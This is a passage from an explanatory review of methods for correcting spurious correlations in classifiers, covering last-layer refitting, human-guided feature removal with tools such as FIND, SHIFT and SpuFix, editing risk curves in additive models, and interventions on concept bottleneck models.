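where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ describes how much features vary within a class, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ describes how far apart the class averages are, and $\dagger$ denotes a generalised inverse. The measure approaches zero as the features collapse. Calculating it exactly for Waterbirds would have taken 150 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers estimated it with random vectors, which took about 2 megabytes.

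They found no sign of collapse during normal training on Waterbirds, CelebA or two text datasets, or after more than three times the usual number of steps. Their results didn't support the second part of the hypothesis either. After ten times the usual number of refitting steps, the final layer was still some way from the maximum-margin solution. A group's margin also correlated only weakly with its test accuracy, at about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments.

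Hill and colleagues then tested group balance directly by varying the size of the minority groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the majority groups. They did this separately for the original training and the refitting, keeping the total amount of data in each stage constant. They compared each refitted model with one trained in a single stage on all the data. Refitting generally helped when the refitting set was better balanced than the training set, and hurt when it was worse balanced.

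They also report that the worst-group accuracies of single-stage and refitted models were strongly correlated. The average correlation was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only about 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which "never" often signals a contradiction. The experiment that changed the balance is better evidence because it shows when refitting beats ordinary training, while these correlations show only that the two scores rise and fall together.

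The explanation also held on the benchmarks with their usual group sizes. Without balancing, refitting on data with the same mix of groups as the training data either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ordinary training. The "free lunch" therefore seems to have come from how the earlier experiments were set up. On Waterbirds, the refitting data came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the researchers balanced the classes during the original training with a method that works badly on those datasets, which left more errors for refitting to correct.

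Balance may not fully explain why refitting helps. In three combinations of balancing methods, a refitted model beat every single-stage model by at least one standard deviation, and Hill and colleagues suggest that which examples are used for refitting may matter. It is also still unclear why ordinary training learns the right feature alongside the spurious one.

### Balancing groups without group labels

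These findings help to explain why two methods improve worst-group accuracy without group labels in the refitting data. The first is class balancing, which gives each label equal total weight. On CelebA, blond women are about 14 per cent of the photographs and blond men 1 per cent. Giving blond and non-blond people half the weight each raises blond men's share from 1 to about 3 per cent, though the groups remain far from equal.

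Correcting for class imbalance can be easier in the final layer than in the whole network. When Hill and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight throughout training on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was very poor. Refitting the last layer of that network on class-balanced data raised it to about the level of the best class-balanced training.

The second method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), uses the model's own errors to find likely members of the minority groups. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80 per cent of the training data and refit its last layer on the other 20 per cent. Each refitting example $i$ has a weight

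$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the original model gave to the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ balances the classes, and $\gamma$ controls how much extra weight the errors receive. With $\gamma = 4.4$, a photograph whose correct label got a probability of 5 per cent counts about 52 times as much as one from the same class at 95 per cent. A penalty also keeps the new layer close to the old one. At $\gamma = 0$ the weights only balance the classes.

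On Waterbirds, $\gamma = 4.4$ gave the four groups 23, 15, 31 and 31 per cent of the total weight, close to an equal split. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4 per cent, not far below DFR's. On CelebA it reached only 82.0 per cent. The original model also does badly on blond women, who outnumber blond men by 14 to 1, so most of the extra weight goes to them. When Qiu and colleagues used the true groups to balance the weights, worst-group accuracy rose to 86 per cent. They then trained a neural network to find balanced weights from the model's predictions and the correct labels, but it also failed, which means that on CelebA these do not contain enough information to replace group labels.

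AFR also relies on the original model's errors to show which examples need more weight. In experiments by Octadion and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy was 68.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 43.4 per cent on CelebA, far below that of DFR on the same features.

### How balanced the refitting set should be

The groups do not need to be exactly balanced. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated how an idealised classifier would perform after training on each of 117,649 mixes of four groups. With equal groups, its average accuracy across the groups was 92.1 per cent. A tenth of the mixes, including some far from equal, gave at least 91.8 per cent. A developer with few photographs of blond men may therefore not need to discard most of their other photographs.

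One alternative to discarding examples is to give the rare ones more weight. The usual choice is the ratio of the class sizes, so that if one class is four times as common, each example of the rarer class counts four times. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too little when the refitting set is small. For an idealised two-class problem with a squared loss, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

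$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the rarer and commoner class, and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of refitting examples. With 200 features, 1,000 examples and a rarer class that makes up 20 per cent, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. With 500 examples or fewer, no weight makes the error rates equal.

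In this analysis, weighting had a lower error rate than discarding examples from the more common class. But when Hill and colleagues balanced groups on CelebA, discarding examples consistently beat weighting. They set the weights using the plain ratio of group sizes, which may partly explain the difference. Both methods are worth trying on held-out data.

### Getting group labels cheaply

DFR needs group labels only for a small set of examples. If a developer can't get enough labels even for that, they can use AFR for the refitting and use the few available labels to choose $\gamma$. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues got most of AFR's improvement with only five group-labelled examples. DFR overfitted with only those five and did worse than ordinary training, although it overtook AFR on CelebA when more labels were available.

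The best version of LaBonte and colleagues' method, selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF), compares the trained network with a copy saved earlier in training, requests labels for examples where the two disagree, and fine-tunes the final layer on those examples. SELF performed nearly as well as DFR while using no group labels, and it needed ordinary labels for less than 3 per cent of the held-out data.

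Another option is to ask someone to describe the failure and let a program assign the groups. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface for people with no machine-learning expertise. It shows photographs from one class in two columns, those the model classified correctly and those it got wrong. The user completes a sentence about what the misclassified images contain, such as "forest" for the waterbirds. CLIP, which scores how well text fits an image, then divides the photographs by whether they match the phrase. The user sees the result and a score for how well the phrase separates errors from correct predictions, and can try another phrase.

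When the user is satisfied, the program applies the same phrase and threshold to the training photographs in that class. This produces two subsets, $D_{\text{match}}$ and $D_{\text{other}}$. The program then refits the final layer to reduce the loss on whichever subset is doing worse:

$$\min_{w}\ \max\big(L(w; D_{\text{match}}),\ L(w; D_{\text{other}})\big)$$

A single phrase therefore does the work of thousands of individual group labels, although some of those labels will be wrong.

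Lee and colleagues tested Clarify with 26 non-experts, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. All the models in the table used the same frozen network.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of the final layer | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Clarify, mean of all participants | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
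| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| DFR with individual group labels | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |

The CelebA results are impressive for so little work, although class balancing alone reached 65.8 per cent. On Waterbirds, the typical participant raised worst-group accuracy by six points but lowered average accuracy by twelve. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the phrase from each participant that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. Identifying that phrase requires group labels, which a developer using Clarify would not normally have.

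Some participants wrote phrases that were too general to help, such as "birds". Others found slices that the researchers had not expected, including people with "dirty blonde" hair. The researchers also used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and described 31 slices where a model did badly. For example, the model recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Refitting raised average accuracy on these slices from 21.1 to 28.7 per cent and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points, but most of the errors remained. Clarify also depends on CLIP, which has limited coverage of specialised images such as medical scans.

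### When the final layer is not enough

Refitting cannot help if the network never learned the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images whose top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half determined the label. In one version, the top digit always matched the label during training, and the network had zero accuracy on the groups where they did not match. Refitting still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck, which is harder to learn. Recovery became possible for the vehicle images when the top digit and label did not match in just 1 per cent of the training images.

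Waterbirds is an easy case for refitting when the network has already trained on ImageNet, as the networks in the original experiments had. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that refitting the last layer of an ImageNet network is enough to reach about 88 per cent accuracy on the worst group. When Chew and Wang (2026) trained smaller networks from random weights in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, DFR raised accuracy on the minority groups only from 67.4 to 73.3 per cent.

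Qiu and colleagues report results for an even harder task, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources, where the source is the spurious property. A model trained in the ordinary way classified only 4.4 per cent of the worst group correctly. DFR raised this to 59.8 per cent, not much better than guessing between two answers, and average accuracy fell from 95.3 to 64.2 per cent.

The developer must also know which property to balance. If a refitting set of skin photographs is balanced only for coloured patches, any link between dark corners and the label remains. AFR can refit the layer without a named property, but choosing its settings well still requires some group labels.

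Even with the right groups, a feature can mix useful and spurious information. Many image networks produce each feature by averaging a signal over the whole picture. If that signal responds to a bird in one place and water in another, the average combines both, and changing its weight in the final layer cannot separate them. Chew and Wang measured how much of the effect on a network's output came from the relevant half of two-part images like those above. The share was 69.9 per cent after ordinary training and 81.6 per cent after DFR. It rose to 95.2 per cent when they replaced the averaging step with a small module that learns which locations to use, and trained it together with the final layer.

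The improvement in accuracy was smaller. Their method beat DFR on all six benchmarks, by 1.2 to 4 percentage points on the minority groups. It had no clear advantage on coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined a network trained on images of skin lesions. It found that some of the features DFR kept responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the coloured patch when there was one. The evidence comes from maps of where each feature was active, and the researchers acknowledge that these maps may be inaccurate.

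Their accuracy figures also give reason for caution. Refitting raised accuracy on cancerous lesions without patches, previously the worst group, from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent. But accuracy on harmless lesions without patches fell from 94.3 to 77.7 per cent, making that the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by 13 points, less than the 21-point gain for the original worst group.

The refitted network also did better on lesions with patches than on those without, whether they were cancerous or harmless. No cancerous lesions in the original data had patches, so the researchers pasted patches onto some to create the missing group. The network may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, and so may still have been using patches to predict the label.

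Hameed and colleagues selected features from all layers before refitting, since the last layer may lack information that earlier layers contain. Compared with DFR, this raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 86.0 to 88.6 per cent. On another set of skin lesions, accuracy rose from 67.3 to 69.7 per cent, a gain about the size of the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, it fell from 92.8 to 90.9 per cent.

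## Letting people switch off features and correct concepts

To refit a final layer, a developer needs examples in which the misleading cue doesn't appear with its usual label, such as waterbirds on land. Sometimes there are none. If every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man, a developer can't train a classifier to ignore gender by selecting examples from that set. A person can still look at what the classifier's features respond to and switch off the ones that track gender. This takes few labels, but judging part of a model is a less familiar task for annotators than judging a review or a photograph.

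### Word clouds and FIND

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, built a tool of this kind for text classifiers. Their classifiers were small networks with 30 features, each responding to certain phrases of two to four words. For each feature, the tool showed a word cloud of the phrases in the training data that activated it most, with the strongest in the largest type. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

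In the main experiments, ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and said which class it suggested, if any. The program compared the majority answer with the weights in the final layer. If the workers thought a cloud was irrelevant, or if it suggested praise to them but the model counted it as evidence of a complaint, the program disabled the feature using a masking matrix $Q$:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big)$$

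Here $f$ is the list of feature values, $W$ holds the final layer's weights, $b$ holds its offsets, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The operator $\odot$ multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the mask $Q$. Every entry of $Q$ starts at one, and setting a column to zero removes the corresponding feature from every class's score. The program then refits $W$ and $b$ on the original training data. Deep feature reweighting needs balanced data for this step, but FIND does not, because the mask stops the refitted layer from using the disabled features.

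A first experiment tested whether people can judge features from word clouds. The classifier was trained on only 500 restaurant reviews to predict sentiment. Disabling the ten features that workers rated highest hurt performance more than disabling the middle ten, and disabling the lowest-rated ten improved it slightly. On a second task with four product categories and 100 training examples, disabling the lowest-rated ten slightly reduced performance, so some features that looked useless still carried information.

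The next experiment was about gender bias. One classifier sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses, a task in which classifiers often get female surgeons and male nurses wrong. Workers were told not to treat gendered words as evidence for either job. Their answers disabled about 11 of the 30 features. Two measures of the gap in error rates between men and women fell, one from 0.250 to 0.163 and the other from 0.338 to 0.149.

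Some of the remaining features mixed gender with occupation. For example, workers kept a feature that responded to "his surgical expertise" because the phrase is about surgery. When a single annotator disabled every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word, the bias fell further. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that here weights each class equally, dropped only from 0.950 to 0.933.

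The same procedure made an abuse detector more biased. Detectors trained on this dataset tend to label harmless texts about women as abusive. Workers disabled 12 features but kept those that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. The bias may have increased because refitting then gave these mixed features more weight. The stricter rule disabled 18 features and reduced the bias on most measures, but it also lowered F1 on the original dataset by 4 per cent.

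FIND had clearer success with a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Many of its features for atheism responded to the names of people who posted often. Workers disabled about 14 features. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects, where those names don't help. People can easily see that "Keith" has nothing to do with atheism, but when a feature responds to a phrase that is both abusive and about women, neither keeping nor disabling the whole feature is right.

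### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

Larger language models make both of FIND's difficulties worse. BERT-base, for instance, has 768 features just before its final layer, and one feature can respond to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's internal values in terms of features that are easier to interpret. It approximates a list of values $x$ as

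$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $b$ is an offset, each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ measures how active that feature is, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both this error and the total activity, so only a few features are active at once. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 times as many features as there were values in $x$, which leaves room for each feature to have a narrow meaning.

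Their correction method, SHIFT, starts by finding the features that matter most to a classifier. Let $m$ be the classifier's loss and $a$ the activity of one feature. Setting $a$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

If a feature has an activity of 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit the activity rises, removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6. A program can estimate this for many features at once, whereas removing them one by one would take too many runs. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that combines the gradient at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. A person then looks at the texts that activate each of the most important features and the words each feature makes more likely. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero, and the developer can retrain the classifier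 on the original data.

They tested SHIFT on a profession classifier built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. SHIFT found 67 important features, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. The table shows results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the prediction matches the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 per cent.

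| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Prediction from similarity to named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
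| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a labelled example of a male nurse or a female professor. The last three rows were meant as upper bounds because they use balanced labels, which SHIFT does not. However, SHIFT beat the automatic choice of 55 features by 13 points on the worst group, so that row is not a true upper bound. The result for neurons, the network's own units, supports the use of autoencoders. Marks and colleagues also tried to judge neurons by eye, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

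The experiment is weaker evidence that SHIFT can reveal an unknown cue, because the researchers who judged the features had built the test around gender. An annotator who did not know what to look for might have kept more of the 55 features. The test also covered only two professions and one very small model. For a larger model, someone must first pay to train the autoencoders. Autoencoders also miss some of what the model computes. In Pythia-70M, they left 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the model's internal values unexplained, and a person cannot switch off a misleading cue that lies in that part.

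### Removing a cue from one class

An object can be misleading evidence for one class and good evidence for another. Graffiti should not make a classifier predict "freight car", but it would be relevant to a class called "street art". In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) studied ImageNet classifiers that label a bird feeder "hummingbird" even when the only animals on it are bees. They removed each misleading cue only from the class it wrongly supported, so that other classes could still use it.

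They split the score for each class $k$ into a constant and a sum of components:

$$s_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_{kl}(x)$$

The components come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a class's training images vary most. One of the components for "hummingbird" responds to feeders. A person reviewed ten components per class, looking at five training photographs that strongly activated each component, heat maps of the relevant regions, and a synthetic image generated to activate it. The person marked a component as spurious if all three indicated that it responded to something other than the object. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the marks, 322 spurious components remained in 233 classes.

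The correction, SpuFix, subtracts only their positive contributions:

$$s_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = s_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big(\alpha_{kl}(x),\, 0\big)$$

where $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for class $k$. If a feeder adds 3 to the hummingbird score, SpuFix takes 3 away. If the component contributes −1, SpuFix leaves it alone. Nobody has to retrain the network.

To test SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious components, showing the misleading object without the real one. They calculated how often a random photograph of the real class got a higher probability for that class than a random photograph of the misleading object. In the network that had supplied the components, SpuFix raised this rate from 63.0 to 76.3 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. The test probably favours SpuFix, because they found most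 of the photographs by searching for high values of the same components that SpuFix subtracts.

They also transferred the corrections to other classifiers, by finding the direction in each one's features that varied most closely with the original component. A second network of the same design, also trained to resist tiny malicious changes to its input, gained almost as much as the first, rising from 65.1 to 76.4 per cent. More accurate classifiers gained much less, with one improving from 80.3 to 81.9 per cent. A version of it first trained on a much larger ImageNet collection, with classes for some of the misleading objects, scored 91.0 per cent without any correction. Thirteen hours of marking is much less work than collecting that much data, but the extra data improved this classifier's score far more.

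### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, changed only one weight per class. A person names the misleading property, such as the background. A program copies the network, gives the copy a new final layer and trains that layer to recognise the property. It then ranks the copy's connections by how important and exclusive they are to the property, and uses the ranking to choose which weight to edit in the original network.

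If $w$ is the list of weights for a class and $w_j$ is the one to edit, the new value is

$$w_j' = -r\,\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j} + (1-r)\,w_j$$

The constant $r$ sets the strength of the edit. In a full edit, where $r = 1$, the new boundary for the class is at right angles to the old one. If there were only two weights, 2 and 1, a full edit of the first would change it to −1, and an edit with $r = 0.1$ would change it to 1.7. A full edit can be extreme when $w_j$ is small. If the first weight were 0.1, it would become −20.

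The method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.3 to 93.2 per cent, about the same as deep feature reweighting, and on CelebA from 48.8 to 84.9 per cent, about three points below deep feature reweighting. Hakemi and colleagues' claim that their method needs no group labels is true only in a narrow sense. For CelebA, they trained the copy on gender labels for all 202,599 photographs. They also choose $r$ by checking how worst-group accuracy changes, which requires knowing the group of at least some examples.

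In another test, the researchers trained a network to separate odd digits from even ones, then tried to remove one digit at a time without affecting the others. This worked for every digit except 3, which they suspect has no features of its own because it shares them with 8.

### Redrawing a risk curve

Switching off a feature is the right correction only if the feature should have no effect. A pneumonia model that treats asthma as a sign of lower risk needs a change of direction instead. A generalised additive model allows this because it has a separate curve for each input:

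$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the patient's risk, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve that a person can inspect and change without altering the others. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presented an editor for such curves. The user can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, or make it only rise or only fall. The editor recalculates accuracy after each change and shows what else the affected patients have in common. It keeps a history, so users can undo any edit.

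*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how a physician used the tool on a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis. The curve for body temperature peaked at about 96°F, although there is no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be at higher risk than one at 95°F. The physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

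Some edits required more specialised knowledge. The curve for breathing rate fluctuated above the normal range. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau at rates typical of asthma and bronchiolitis, which seldom require treatment for sepsis. The physician instead chose the smallest change that made the curve rise steadily. For very low blood pressure, where many readings are errors, the physician raised the predicted risk, accepting more false alarms to avoid missing a sick child.

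A machine-learning researcher edited a pneumonia model after discussing the changes with a physician. The predicted risk fell sharply after the age of 100, so they raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. This affected 28 patients in a sample of 5,000 and caused two new false alarms. They also set the effect of asthma to zero, which gives patients with asthma an average risk. They could have raised this risk further, but the records reflect the extra care these patients received, so they do not show by how much.

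The hospital planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for use, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the edits improved decisions about patients. Accuracy on past records is a poor substitute for that measurement, because the original curves were fitted to similar records. The edits therefore depend largely on the physicians' judgement.

In a study with seven data scientists, all seven gave the tool the highest possible rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about a loan model that gave slightly lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, perhaps because such people have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five removed it anyway, and one explained that a model should not penalise people for having no debt. The tool cannot distinguish an edit like this, which enforces a value, from one that corrects a factual error.

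### Concept bottleneck models

Editing a curve changes the prediction for every patient in that range. A concept bottleneck model also lets a person correct one prediction at a time. It first estimates a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those estimates:

$$\hat{c}_k = g_k(x), \qquad \hat{p} = h(\hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_m)$$

Each $g_k$ is a detector for one concept, and $h$ is the label predictor. Suppose a skin cancer model estimates a 20 per cent chance of streaks and a 90 per cent chance of dots, and its label predictor calculates

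$$z = -2 + 3\,\hat{c}_{\text{streaks}} + 1.5\,\hat{c}_{\text{dots}}$$

This gives $z = -0.05$, or a 49 per cent chance of melanoma. A dermatologist who sees streaks changes the 0.2 to 1, which raises $z$ to 2.35 and the chance of melanoma to 91 per cent. Researchers call such a correction an intervention.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested interventions on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They added a fixed amount to the value of each concept labelled as present, rather than overwriting the value. As a control, they shuffled which concepts received the addition, keeping the number per photograph the same.

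| Change to the concept values | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct predictions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | | |
| Small addition | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |
| Addition twice as large | 77.22% | 61.12% | 17.82% |
| Addition four times as large | 71.74% | 59.43% | 24.46% |
| All values replaced by the labels | 58.64% | 54.44% | 40.07% |
| Small addition to shuffled concepts | 53.54% | | |

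The small addition corrected about 830 predictions and broke about 440. Larger additions corrected almost no additional errors but broke many more correct predictions. The control shows that the gain depends on which concepts receive the addition.

However, these corrections came from an object detector that searches photographs for things described in words, not from a person. For each training photograph, Shi and colleagues told the detector to look only for concepts associated with the bird's true species. If they labelled the test photographs in the same way, the labels partly reveal the species, because the detector could mark a concept as present only if it was on the correct species' list. The shuffled control cannot rule this out, because shuffling removes that information too.

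Another of their experiments suggests that the clue could be powerful. For each ImageNet photograph, they deleted the values of all concepts that were not on the list the detector had used. This raised accuracy from 81.91 to 86.46 per cent without anyone correcting a concept. The intervention on ImageNet raised it only slightly more, from 81.74 to 87.06 per cent. It is therefore unclear how much a person correcting concepts by eye would improve either model.

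### Making a concept correction last

Overwriting a concept does not correct a systematic error. If the detector misses faint streaks, it will miss them in the next patient, and the dermatologist will have to make the same correction again. One remedy is to save the corrected values and retrain the detector on them.

A program can also reuse corrections without retraining. It stores each correction with the features of the image that prompted it. For each new image, it finds the stored image with the most similar features and applies the same correction if the distance between the two is within a set limit. If the limit is too generous, a correction to one bird's wing colour will spread to birds whose wings the detector got right, while a limit that is too strict means the correction will almost never apply. The method also assumes that the detector gets the same concept wrong in images with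 similar features, which may not hold if the features don't capture the concept.

When a model misuses a concept, a person can change the link between that concept and a class for all inputs. Shi and colleagues found that their ImageNet model confused barber chairs with barbershops, partly because it associated "a customer" more strongly with barbershops. Making the two associations equal corrected five predictions and introduced two errors in a sample of 100 photographs. They traced the imbalance to a language model that had supplied the associations for training. It gave "a customer" a similarity of 0.36 to "barbershop" and 0.31 to "barber chair".

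### Concept leakage

Interventions rest on the assumption that a concept's value gives the label predictor information only about that concept. In concept leakage, the value also carries other information about the label. A detector might output 0.2 for one kind of mole without streaks and 0.4 for another, and the label predictor could learn to use the difference. A dermatologist who correctly replaces both values with 0 then removes information the model was using.

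Leakage can be so severe that the concepts mean nothing. Shi and colleagues explain why this can happen in models where both steps are linear. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of image features, the concept values are $W_C\,\varphi(x)$ and the label scores are $W_F W_C\,\varphi(x)$. When there are at least as many concepts as features, then for almost any random $W_C$ there is a $W_F$ such that

$$W_F W_C = W$$

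where $W$ is the final layer of an ordinary classifier. The model then matches that classifier's accuracy although its "concepts" are random mixtures of features. To limit this, Shi and colleagues based each prediction on only five concepts. Some names still fitted poorly. For 60 of the bird concepts, they showed a vision-language model the concept's name, a group of photographs with high values for it and a random group. It picked the right group 77 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

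In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) used pictures of cartoon robots to test how leakage affects interventions. A known rule assigns each robot to one of two types based on its body parts. The researchers trained concept bottleneck models on several sets of concepts, then replaced the estimated concepts with their true values. An ordinary neural network without concepts scored 88 per cent.

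| Concepts | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy with all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Those that determine the type | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator would list from the training images | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotator's list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

Correcting the concepts made the model worse whenever a program had chosen or labelled them. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's concept estimates to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model judges to be present, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models must have been using information in the unrounded values. The researchers saw the same drop after interventions on two real datasets. A developer can run this rounding test without new annotations before asking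 anyone to correct concepts.

### Missing concepts and unreliable corrections

Even with good labels, the model using the annotator's list of concepts did not beat the ordinary network. The training images showed only six of the ten kinds of robot foot, so the list had no concept for the other four. With every listed concept corrected, the model correctly classified 92 per cent of robots with the six kinds of foot seen in training, but only 77 per cent of those with the other four. Three other designs, which pass extra information from the image to the label predictor, did not beat the ordinary network either.

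The person making corrections will also make mistakes, and their effect depends on which concepts they involve. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model that looked at the pictures. Both were right about 80 per cent of the time. With the set of concepts that determine the type and the annotator's list, the expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11 per cent. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, but the language model could only guess whether a robot had knees. The concept detector could only guess this too, so this concept needed correcting most often. An annotator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be.

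The knee example also shows that switching off a concept can conflict with correcting it. When the researchers set this concept's weight to zero, the model became more accurate without interventions because it no longer relied on a guess. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unchanged model, which ended up more accurate. Disabling a badly detected concept makes sense if the model will run unattended, but not if a person who can see the concept will check its predictions.

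Checking more concepts can also add more work than it saves. In another test, models had to decide whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, which depends on 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The models had to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the boards they decided and pass the rest to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues measured the work saved as the share of boards decided minus the average share of concepts that a person checked. For a design that learns concepts and labels together, this was 53 per cent without any checks, 67 per cent when a person checked up to three concepts on each doubtful board, and 58 per cent when the person checked all 27. These figures varied widely between runs. The figure was probably lower with all 27 checks because the label predictor's confidence stayed low on boards that broke only a few rules, so many still went to a person after every concept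 had been checked.

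## Using a few labels to reweight prediction heads and experts

A developer can train several prediction heads that all fit the training data but give different answers on other inputs, then use a few labelled examples to find out which heads to trust. Unlike correcting concepts, this doesn't require a model with named intermediate values, and annotators only have to label inputs. The developer also has to estimate far fewer numbers from the labels than when refitting a whole final layer.

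### Making heads disagree

The approach comes from DivDis, which Lee and colleagues proposed in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. DivDis attaches several heads, usually two, to one network and trains them on two datasets. The first is labeled, like the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The second is unlabeled and comes from the setting where the model will be used, so it should include some cows on sand.

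Every head has to predict the labels in the first set. On the second set, a penalty pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions, so that one head's answer gives no information about another's. If $f_i$ is a head and $\hat{y}_i$ is its prediction on the unlabelled data, the loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat{y}_i;\hat{y}_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

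The mutual information $I$ is zero when two heads' predictions are independent. The last term compares each head's mix of predictions with the expected mix of labels $p(y)$, which stops a head from predicting "cow" for every unlabelled animal. Lee and colleagues chose independence over constant disagreement because a head that always predicts the opposite of another still relies on the same feature.

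In the second stage, people label a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. A person can also choose a head by looking at heat maps of the image regions each one uses. For images that paired a handwritten digit with a vehicle, the maps showed one head responding to the digit and the other to the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head from the maps for one training image.

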